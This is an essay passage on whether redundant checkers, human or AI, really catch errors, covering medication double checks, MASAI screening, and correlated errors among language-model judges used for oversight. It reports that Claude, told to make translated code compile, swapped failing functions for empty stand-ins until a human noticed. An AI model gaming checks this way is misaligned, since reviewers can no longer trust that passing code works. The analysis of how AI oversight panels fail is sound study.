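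The checks could fail without anyone being lazy. Each pilot treated the other's judgment as the check, and each controller could assume that the helicopters were the other's job. Because nobody spoke up, nobody seemed worried, and the mistake looked safer. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. People in an unclear situation look to others for a sign of danger, but the others are also waiting for one.

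The accident doesn't show that fewer people would have done better. A single pilot who made the same identification might have fired too. But a pilot who knew nobody else had identified the helicopters might have looked again. One disaster can't settle which is more likely, and nobody records the many occasions when a second pilot says no. Experiments can compare people who work alone with people who share a task.

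### Bystanders

The best-known experiments on shared responsibility concern emergencies. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom from separate rooms. One of the voices was a recording of someone who seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were.

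These percentages are for each person, but the victim needs only one helper. If two people each respond 62% of the time, independently of each other, at least one responds about 86% of the time (1 − 0.38²). With five people who each respond 31% of the time, at least one responds about 84% of the time (1 − 0.69⁵). Each person was half as likely to help in the larger group, but by this calculation the victim's chances hardly changed. This is close to Cheng's borderline case, in which extra people neither help nor harm.

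So the experiment does not support the popular version of the finding, which Norman repeats, that a crime is less likely to be reported when more people witness it. In 2020, Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely when more people were present.

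Checkers in an organization have less information than witnesses of a street fight, who can see the fight and whether anyone has intervened. A nurse who looks at a signature on a form can't see whether the colleague who signed it read the label. Similarly, the students on the intercom couldn't tell what the other listeners were doing. The street recordings are therefore good evidence against the idea that groups generally fail to act, but weaker evidence about checks that colleagues can't observe.

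### Two people watching one machine

Monitoring a machine is closer to the work Sagan had in mind. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin gave people several tasks at once, including watching an automated process that sometimes failed. Participants could cross-check the automation, but this took effort, and they usually found nothing wrong. Some worked alone, while others learned that a crewmate was monitoring the same automation and that both were responsible for it.

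In one of these experiments, participants with a crewmate cross-checked the automation significantly less than those who worked alone. Two crewmates combined did not make significantly more checks than one person working alone. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, participants who shared the task were also more likely to miss unexpected failures. The effect was smaller among people who expected individual feedback afterward.

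Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested the effect of feedback more directly. Cymek told some participants who shared the task that only the team's performance would count, and told the others that they would receive individual feedback after the experiment. Those who expected no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone. As pairs, they did no better than one person alone. Those who expected individual feedback each did about as well as people who worked alone, and as pairs they found more failures than one person did.

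A drop of 25% in each person's performance would not normally cancel the benefit of a second person. Suppose a lone monitor finds 60% of failures, and each member of a pair finds 45%. If they miss failures independently, the pair finds about 70%. The drop would cancel the gain only if a lone monitor already found almost 90% of failures. Otherwise, the two monitors must have tended to overlook the same failures, or the experiment was too small to detect a modest gain. Individual feedback is a remedy for reduced effort, which is a separate problem from monitors overlooking the same failures.

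An earlier experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation failed to report and to follow an automated instruction that other instruments contradicted. The second person brought no measurable benefit, but the experiment does not show whether each member tried less hard or both relied on the same misleading automation.

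### Two nurses and one syringe

Many hospitals require a double check for certain medicines, in which a second nurse verifies the drug, the dose and the patient before the first nurse gives the medicine. In an independent check, each nurse works through the steps without hearing the other's answers. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by naming the drug and asking for agreement.

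In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies for evidence that double-checking works and rated only three as good. One of those three found significantly fewer errors with double checks, one found no significant difference, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rules. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient, which doesn't show that double-checking fails.

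Several of the studies had serious flaws. In one hospital trial of insulin injections, the researchers found errors in the single-check group by reading patients' records but relied on anonymous self-reports in the double-check group. People report fewer errors than a reviewer finds, so this comparison favored double-checking. Even so, the difference in error rates was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the same nurse giving many of the injections.

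The largest trial, published in 1992, covered more than 129,000 doses on three geriatric wards. Nurses made 2.12 recorded errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks, so the second nurse prevented about one recorded error per 1,160 doses. The researchers estimated that single-checking would save 17 hours of work per 1,000 doses, which means that preventing each recorded error took about 20 hours. The true figure was probably lower, because the researchers relied partly on voluntary reports and must have missed many errors.

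In the trial that Koyama and colleagues rated as good, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) planted errors in the care of a simulated patient and watched 43 pairs of nurses. With a single check, 9% detected a wrong dose and 54% a wrong drug. With a double check, the figures were 33% and 100%. Two independent checkers, each with the single checker's chance of success, would detect only about 17% of the wrong doses and 79% of the wrong drugs, which suggests that something besides the second nurse was helping the pairs. The drug may explain the difference, because the double-check group handled insulin and the single-check group a sedative, and nurses may take more care with insulin anyway. The sample was also small. In a few pairs, the second nurse made matters worse by reassuring a colleague who had rightly been worried.

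Nurses' practice on a ward can differ greatly from the procedure a trial or policy specifies. In 2016, researchers shadowed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses and explained step by step how to do it. Nurses almost always involved a second person, but they made an independent check for only 36 of these doses, or 1%. They made a primed check for 92.5% and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

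The required double checks made no measurable difference to the error rate. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, and found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. After they adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the data were consistent with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, and that time cost the hospital an estimated 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. The study could not show whether independent checks work, because the nurses did so few of them.

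The nurses did make fewer errors when they chose to have a dose double-checked. The second check was optional for 1,577 doses, mostly of less dangerous medicines, and the nurses asked for one on about a quarter of these. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask. As with the air traffic controllers who gathered around a busy colleague, the extra checker arrived when someone thought an error was likely. But nurses who choose to ask for help may also be more careful in other ways, so the second check may not explain the whole difference.

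A trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, measured both individual effort and the pair's success. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations. The same nurses prepared some sets of medicines with a single check and others with an independent double check, in random order. The researchers had planted errors in both. The last column of the table gives the share of errors that two nurses would detect if each were as careful as when working alone and they missed errors independently.

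| Nurses | One nurse detected | Two nurses detected | Expected from two independent nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, adding a second nurse reduced missed errors by only about half as much as it would have if the two checks had been independent. The pairs missed 22% of the errors instead of the expected 11%. Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence gives almost exactly the observed rate, although part of the shortfall in this trial came from reduced effort.

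The researchers tested for shirking by comparing how many errors nurses detected when checking alone with how many the same nurses detected as the first of two checkers. Less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when they were alone. If that ratio applies to the 73% they detected alone, each detected about 58% as first checker. Two independent checkers at that rate would together detect about 82% of errors, but the pairs detected 67%. Shirking therefore seems to explain only part of the shortfall. The rest may come from errors that both nurses were likely to overlook, or from second checkers who deferred to the first.

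Experienced nurses came close to the result for independent checkers. The trial does not show why, though a nurse with more experience may find it easier to disagree with a colleague. The figures for less experienced nurses are too uncertain to show whether the second check made them perform worse or made no difference. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The researchers concluded that double-checking may be unsuitable as a universal rule and recommended improving single checks.

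Emergencies leave even less opportunity for a careful second look. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses had 29 chances to intercept an error made before the double check. All 29 errors reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error. If their double checks had caught 10% of such errors, the chance of missing all 29 would have been about 5%.

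Much of this has causes other than laziness. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies, ten on why nurses skip or weaken the second check and four on ways to make them follow the rules more often. Nurses did so because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. They also left out checks when they judged the risk to be low or trusted a colleague's accuracy. An individual nurse may be right to save time in this way, especially when another patient is waiting. But if both nurses rely on each other's accuracy, as the two pilots did over Iraq, neither is checking. Nurses followed the rules more often when given reminders, training with feedback or barcode systems that record each check, though Zhao and colleagues found the evaluations limited and inconsistent. A barcode system can record that a second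 nurse was present, but not whether that nurse thought about the dose.

Some hospitals have begun to drop the second nurse's check. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* describes an evaluation that followed 4,417 children over 40 months after a hospital stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, lengths of stay and deaths in the hospital did not increase. But according to Koyama and colleagues, only about 1% to 4% of medication errors cause harm, so a small rise in serious harm would be hard to detect among so few patients. A larger test is under way in Britain, where a five-year program that began in January 2025 aims to design a safer single check and test it in a trial (Halligan, 2025). The researchers want to find out whether hospitals can reduce double-checking and save money without harming more patients.

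## What happens when a machine replaces the second person?

A hospital that drops its second nurse relies on one person's care, while other organizations keep the second check but give much of it to a machine. The largest test of this is in breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* points out, a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes this hard to sustain in several countries.

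### Fewer radiologists per mammogram

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for signs of cancer. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

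*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the software group went to a single radiologist. That is an average of 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2. This 45% reduction is close to the 44% cut in workload that the trial recorded.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main result, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 with two radiologists. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial does not show that the software reduced them. It does rule out an increase of more than 20%, which is what the researchers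 had set out to do. About 1.5% of healthy women in each group had a false alarm.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening with the software also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it. That is about 75 extra cancers among some 53,000 women, yet the same group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light in the next two years if screening had missed them. Finding them early may save some lives, but some might never have done harm. Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Most of that rise comes from the extra detections rather than the drop in interval cancers.

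MASAI tested whether screening as a whole missed more cancers when radiologists did less of the reading. It could not separate the effects of the software's two jobs, choosing which mammograms got a second radiologist and helping the first one. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing software as a direct replacement for the second radiologist. Screening found about 4% more cancers with software and one radiologist than with two radiologists, and about 2% fewer with software alone. By those figures, the remaining radiologist added only about 6% to what the software found alone.

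A low score in MASAI removed the second radiologist and may also have reassured the first. This matters most if the software and the radiologists tend to miss the same cancers, and there is some evidence that they do. In a retrospective study, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings). If the software's misses were independent of the radiologists', the two percentages should be similar, although part of the gap must exist because some interval cancers were not yet visible at screening. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but barely changed the second, at 44.5%, so the upgrade helped only with cancers that radiologists already find.

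The trial also provides little evidence about what else a clinic loses when it needs fewer radiologists. A second radiologist can cover for a sick colleague, or notice that the software has started scoring mammograms oddly after an update. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying the results could justify using AI to free radiologists for other clinical tasks. Those radiologists remain available as a reserve if they stay in the same clinic, but not if the clinic cuts their posts.

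### One pilot at the controls

The second person's other jobs are harder to overlook in a cockpit. Aircraft manufacturers and others in the industry want to know whether one pilot could fly a large airliner during the cruise while the other rests, and perhaps eventually whether one pilot could handle the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas. Researchers led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre consulted manufacturers, ran surveys and workshops with people in the industry, and conducted simulator experiments. They published their final report in June 2025, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

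They concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise is as safe as two. EASA's five main concerns are detecting that a pilot has become incapacitated, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, cross-checks, and physiological needs. Sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, matters because the resting pilot is the reserve, and a reserve who needs several minutes to think clearly may be too slow.

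Only the cross-checks concern catching another person's mistakes, which is what MASAI tested. The other items on the list concern whether anyone fit to fly is at the controls. Software that checked every input perfectly would not help if the only pilot at the controls had fainted, unless it could also detect that and either fly the aircraft or wake the other pilot in time.

The study took the current cockpit as its reference, so it did not test an aircraft designed to do without the second pilot. A failure to demonstrate equal safety also does not show that accidents would increase. EASA now wants manufacturers to first develop "smart cockpit" technology, including monitoring of the pilots' alertness, and prove its benefit on flights with two pilots before it would consider removing one. This is slower than a trial like MASAI, but airline crashes are so rare that a trial large enough to compare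 crash rates would be impractical.

### Inspecting after a robot

MASAI and the cockpit study both address whether a machine can do what a person did. A machine may also change how well the remaining person works. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found.

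The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board each participant looked at. The robot's marks were right for the first 240 images, which contained 72 defects. In the last 80 images, the robot missed 5 of 24 defects. Participants who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those 5, and participants who followed the robot found 3.3.

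Both groups looked at about the same area for about the same time, and both said they tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot looked without fully taking in what they saw. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, people who checked after an almost faultless human colleague made fewer checks over time. An employer who logged how long each inspector spent on a board could detect that drop, but would not have noticed any difference between these two groups.

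The robot still improved the combined result. Assuming participants left its correct marks in place, robot and person together found about 22.3 of the last 24 defects, or 93%. People working alone found about 80% of defects over the whole experiment. But if the people who followed the robot had been as attentive as those who worked alone, the total would have been 23.2. Their lapse in attention roughly doubled the number of defects that both missed, from 0.8 to 1.7.

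The evidence is limited to five defects and a session of about 90 minutes. The robot did not inspect anything, because the researchers had prepared its marks in advance. Nobody followed a human colleague, so the experiment cannot show whether a robot makes people less attentive than a person would. It measured how well a second checker finds what the first one missed, but not whether that checker could still do the whole job after years of relying on the robot.

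*When robots reshape teams*, a study of search-and-rescue teams, criticizes the "substitution myth", the assumption that a robot can replace a person without changing anything else if it performs the task equally well. Teams with a robot found as many victims as all-human teams, but measurements of brain activity suggested that their human members interacted differently.

### Code that Claude writes and reviews

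Software companies are going further and faster than clinics or airlines. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Ducellier (2026), in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, put the figure at 90% in October 2026, after Anthropic had filed to go public.

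In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Quantity still matters for review, because a person or a machine has to read every line.

Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent one hour a day reviewing code and four hours writing it. If the same engineer now spends all five hours reviewing eight times as much code, each line gets about 60% as much review time as before. Each line also loses an earlier check, because no person thought about it while writing it. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it, and says that human review will hold back AI development if people can't keep up.

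Anthropic has added an automated Claude reviewer that checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they join the codebase. When the company tried it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's website.

This is good evidence that an AI reviewer can add something to human review, because all those bugs had got past skilled engineers, but it is weak evidence that the reviewer could replace them. A test that uses only bugs people missed cannot show how many bugs people catch that Claude would miss, and a company would need to know that before replacing them. Anthropic also says its engineers wrote the code in that test, whereas the reviewer now reads mostly code written by Claude, whose blind spots it may share.

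Research has changed less than coding, because people still choose most of the goals. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, though their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A researcher who sets the goal and reads the result sees few of the steps in between, and so has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

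This does not mean that AI companies have fewer employees. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts Anthropic's yearly revenue at $6.6 million per employee. The revenue reported in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) comes to about $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Together these figures imply a staff of roughly 5,000 or more. Among businesses in general, Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) found that companies that invested heavily in AI increased their headcount by 10.2% over the following two years, although companies that are growing anyway may also be more willing to spend on AI.

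So human backup can become thinner even if the number of people doesn't fall. At Anthropic, each person now has more work to watch. The company's figures show who wrote the code, not how closely anyone read it before approving it, and other laboratories may organize their reviews differently. But the direction is clear enough. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the company's securities filing, the core of its business plan is to make AI that develops its own successors.

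### Half a million lines in eleven days

One project shows in detail what can replace human reading. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. This is an insider's account, since Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought it in 2025, though Willison (2026), an outside programmer, found evidence on a personal computer that Anthropic's coding tool was running on the translated version.

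Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the translation took 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day, with one engineer in charge and about 64 copies of Claude working at the busiest times. A person working eight-hour days would have to read 100 lines a minute to keep up. At a tenth of that speed, or one line every six seconds, the reading alone would take 112 working days. Reading the finished change would take even longer, because it added just over a million lines.

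Sumner therefore relied mainly on other checks. Two Claude reviewers, working in separate sessions, examined every line, and Sumner told them to look for reasons the code was wrong. They saw the changes but not the reasoning of the Claude that had written them, so the review was more like an independent double check in a hospital than a primed one. In one case they caught code that would have released the same piece of memory twice. The code looked plausible, and the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, had accepted it.

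Bun also had an existing set of tests that made more than a million comparisons. Sumner merged the new version only after it passed every test on six combinations of operating system and processor, with none deleted or skipped. Because the tests were older than the translation, they were independent of Claude's translation mistakes in a way that another Claude reviewer could not be.

Sumner read a lot of the code, comparing the two languages side by side, but spent more of the time supervising the process. At one point, when told to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long justification, and the problem stopped within hours. Correcting the instruction once was far quicker than finding every stand-in by hand. The correction worked because one person understood what the code was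 for and was watching closely enough to see that Claude had misunderstood the instruction.

By early July, less than two months after the merge, users and developers had found 19 errors that the translation introduced, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. The team fixed all of them, and the new version also removed 128 older bugs. One of the 19 came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages but meant something different. Rust dropped a necessary step from the version that users received, although the version for developers worked. A person comparing the two line by line might well have missed it too.

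This is a strong result, but Bun was an unusually good candidate. The old program supplied the right answer for each test, and the person in charge had written its first version. A laboratory that writes code for a new experiment has no older version to compare it with, and a wrong result may look like a discovery.

### Which human backups shrink?

The evidence is stronger for some kinds of backup than for others.

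| Human backup | Documented change | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Second readers | MASAI cut radiologists' reading by 44%. Claude reviewed every line of the new Bun, and Sumner read only part of it. | Each line of code at Anthropic probably gets less human attention than in 2024. |
| Colleagues who know the neighboring job | An Anthropic employee describes Claude replacing small favors between colleagues. | Fewer people may understand each other's work well enough to take it over. |
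| Spare capacity in an emergency | EASA's study could not show that one pilot in the cruise is as safe as two. | Engineers probably could not take over Claude's share of the work if it stopped. |

The unnamed employee quoted by Anthropic recalled colleagues asking each other for help with a script, and said each request created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster and creates no debt, but it leaves one colleague knowing less about what the other is doing. On the aircraft carriers, sailors could form a shadow reserve because they had learned each other's jobs. A company whose employees stop exchanging favors may lose some of that knowledge without deciding to.

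Claude can also widen what people know. Anthropic reports that its staff now cover a broader range of work, so their knowledge could overlap more with their colleagues'. But someone who can direct Claude in an unfamiliar area may not be able to take over the work there. Another employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bun's developers reduced this risk by keeping the new code as close as possible to the old. According to Sumner, anyone who understood the Zig version could understand the Rust one, so the rest of the team did not have to relearn the program.

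Spare capacity could shrink even more. If Claude writes 90% of a company's code and becomes unavailable, the engineers would have to write ten times as much as usual to keep up, and no company has that much capacity in reserve. This may not matter for most research, since a project can be delayed, but it would matter for an urgent security repair.

While Claude is working, however, it gives a company more capacity in an emergency. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers, and it found the setting responsible in about two hours, when this would normally have taken two or three days. A company would not have that help if a fault in Claude, or in the computers that run it, caused the emergency.

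## Are many AI systems many independent checkers?

The two Claude reviewers that read every line of the new Bun were copies of the model that had written it. Hiring a second human reviewer can take months, but a company can start a second copy of a model in seconds, and a hundred copies almost as easily. It could also use a different model from the same developer or one from a competitor. The protection these checkers provide depends on whether they miss the same errors.

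### Random and systematic errors

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on two runs. Two models can therefore each score 90% on a test for different reasons. One might have a 10% chance of getting each question wrong, while the other always gets the same 10% of questions wrong.

Taking the majority answer from repeated runs of a model nearly eliminates random errors. If each run has an independent 10% chance of error on every question, the majority of three runs is wrong 2.8% of the time and the majority of nine runs about 0.1%. Systematic errors recur on every run, so a model that always fails on the same 10% of questions still fails on them after nine runs.

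Most real models lie between these extremes, with a different chance of error on each question. A majority vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right in 60% of runs, the majority of 101 runs is right about 98% of the time. If it gets the question right in only 40% of runs, voting raises the chance of a wrong answer from 60% to about 98%.

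A different model can correct one model's systematic errors only if it doesn't get the same questions wrong. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, often by similar methods, so it is far from certain that the models will err on different questions.

### Counting the effective checkers

Researchers measure the overlap between two checkers' mistakes with the correlation of their errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both checkers err on exactly the same questions. For two checkers with the same miss rate, ρ equals the degree of dependence *a* in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, where 0.143 counts as moderate dependence and 0.5 as high.

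If the errors of *n* checkers have an average correlation of ρ, together they give about as much evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent checkers. This is the effective number of checkers. The formula comes from survey sampling, where neighbors tend to give similar answers, so ten interviews on one street are worth fewer than ten across a city.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

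The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. With the same correlation, a hundred judges would count as about 2.5, and no number of judges would count as more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. As in the beta-factor model, adding checkers does not remove the errors they share.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. On 29 of the 51, all nine models gave the same wrong answer, so a person who trusted unanimous votes would have accepted those 29 errors. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for the majority in Kohli's simulation of independent judges.

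Rewording the instructions or making the models' answers more random hardly changed the effective number. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, which suggests that they also share faulty lines of reasoning.

People are not independent judges either. Kohli estimates that ten people count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on three tasks of this kind. Comparing them with the models favors people, because the answer most people gave was counted as correct, so most of them could never be wrong on the same item. Kohli also included many ambiguous sentences, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models counted as only 2.67 independent judges.

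### Different developers, similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. For pairs of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. In a collection of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. In a collection of 349 models answering questions with more options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

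Shared origins explain part of this. In the larger collection, pairs from the same developer agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. Accuracy also mattered. In the smaller collection, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often, while sharing a developer added only 2 points.

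Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces, but they did not establish why.

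Faulty tests may account for some of the trend. If an answer key is wrong, good models will agree on an answer the test marks wrong, and better models will do so more often. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 exam questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. Seven questions out of more than 12,000 are too few to explain the whole trend, though other questions may have had less obvious flaws.

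Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on a task closer to checking, in which a judge picks the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving each of five small open-weight models two different sets of instructions. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

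Three leading models from different developers, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right far more often (91% to 93% of the time). But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, above the level the handbook calls high dependence. Three Gemini models, all from Google, had a correlation of 0.42 on the same items. Using models from three developers instead of one therefore did not make the judges more independent.

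Copies of one model can overlap even more. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a correlation of 0.80 between repeated runs of a single model, compared with 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy.

| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One model run three times (Chen) | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Three different models of similar accuracy (Chen) | 0.42 | 1.6 |
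| Three models from one developer (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Three leading models from three developers (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small models with two sets of instructions each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The effective numbers in the first two rows come from applying the formula to Chen's correlations. The tasks differ between studies, so small differences in the table mean little.

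The panel with the highest effective number is not the best one to have. Hossain and colleagues warn that the number does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows why. If two checkers are wrong with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, both are wrong with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

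Two leading models that are each wrong on 8% of items, with an error correlation of 0.56, are both wrong on about 4.8% of items. Two small models that are each wrong on 34%, with an error correlation of 0.20, are both wrong on about 16%. The leading models share a larger fraction of their errors, but they are both wrong less often because each makes far fewer errors.

### Judges that favor similar models

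A checker that makes the same mistake as the author will probably approve the mistake. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that the graders overestimated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer. The graders also underestimated more accurate models, because they marked a right answer as wrong whenever their own answer was wrong.

Earlier researchers had found that models rate their own answers too favorably, a bias they called self-preference. Goel and colleagues tested whether using a different model as the judge solves this problem. They had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

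In one example, a large model from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of the answers from a larger model in the Llama family. This ranked the two in the wrong order, since the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

These experiments used exam questions, so they don't show how large the bias would be in a review of code or research. But they give Anthropic a reason to test its automated reviewer on Claude's mistakes as well as on old bugs from human engineers.

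### What an average correlation hides

A laboratory also needs to know how often every checker misses the same error, and the average correlation doesn't determine this. Suppose three checkers each make 100 mistakes in 1,000 items, and each pair shares 40 of them. The average correlation is 0.33 and the effective number is 1.8. Both panels in the table fit this description.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
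|---|---|---|
| Items that all three get wrong | 40 | 0 |
| Items that exactly two get wrong | 0 | 120 |
| Items that exactly one gets wrong | 180 | 60 |
| Items that the majority gets wrong | 40 | 120 |

If one objection is enough to stop an error, panel B stops every error and panel A lets 40 through. If the majority decides, panel A makes 40 mistakes and panel B makes 120, which is more than one checker would make alone. Both panels have the same effective number, so a laboratory cannot use it to determine which panel it has.

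Chen showed that this ambiguity exists for any panel of three or more, and measured how often every model in a large panel fails. Sixty-seven models from 21 developers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The prediction was accurate for panels of two but became steadily worse as Chen added models.

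Some problems were apparently hard for every model for the same reason, and correlations between pairs of models capture this shared difficulty poorly. Voting among these 67 models, or choosing which one to trust on each problem, could have given the right answer on at most 94.8% of the problems. The best single model scored 83.6%, so combining models could in principle have helped. But in a separate test with 15 models, Chen tried four ways of predicting which model to trust on each question, and they achieved little or none of the possible gain.

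The form of the question also made a large difference. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two forms. With multiple-choice options, at least one model was right on every question. When the models had to write their own answers, there were 10 questions that no model got right. One likely reason is that in a large panel, some model will often pick the right option by luck.

Research problems rarely come with a list of options, so multiple-choice tests probably make a panel look safer than it would be in a laboratory. The figure of 10 is less certain than the mathematics result because a panel of five AI models graded the written answers.

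### A million moves without an error

The strongest evidence for using copies of one model comes from the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

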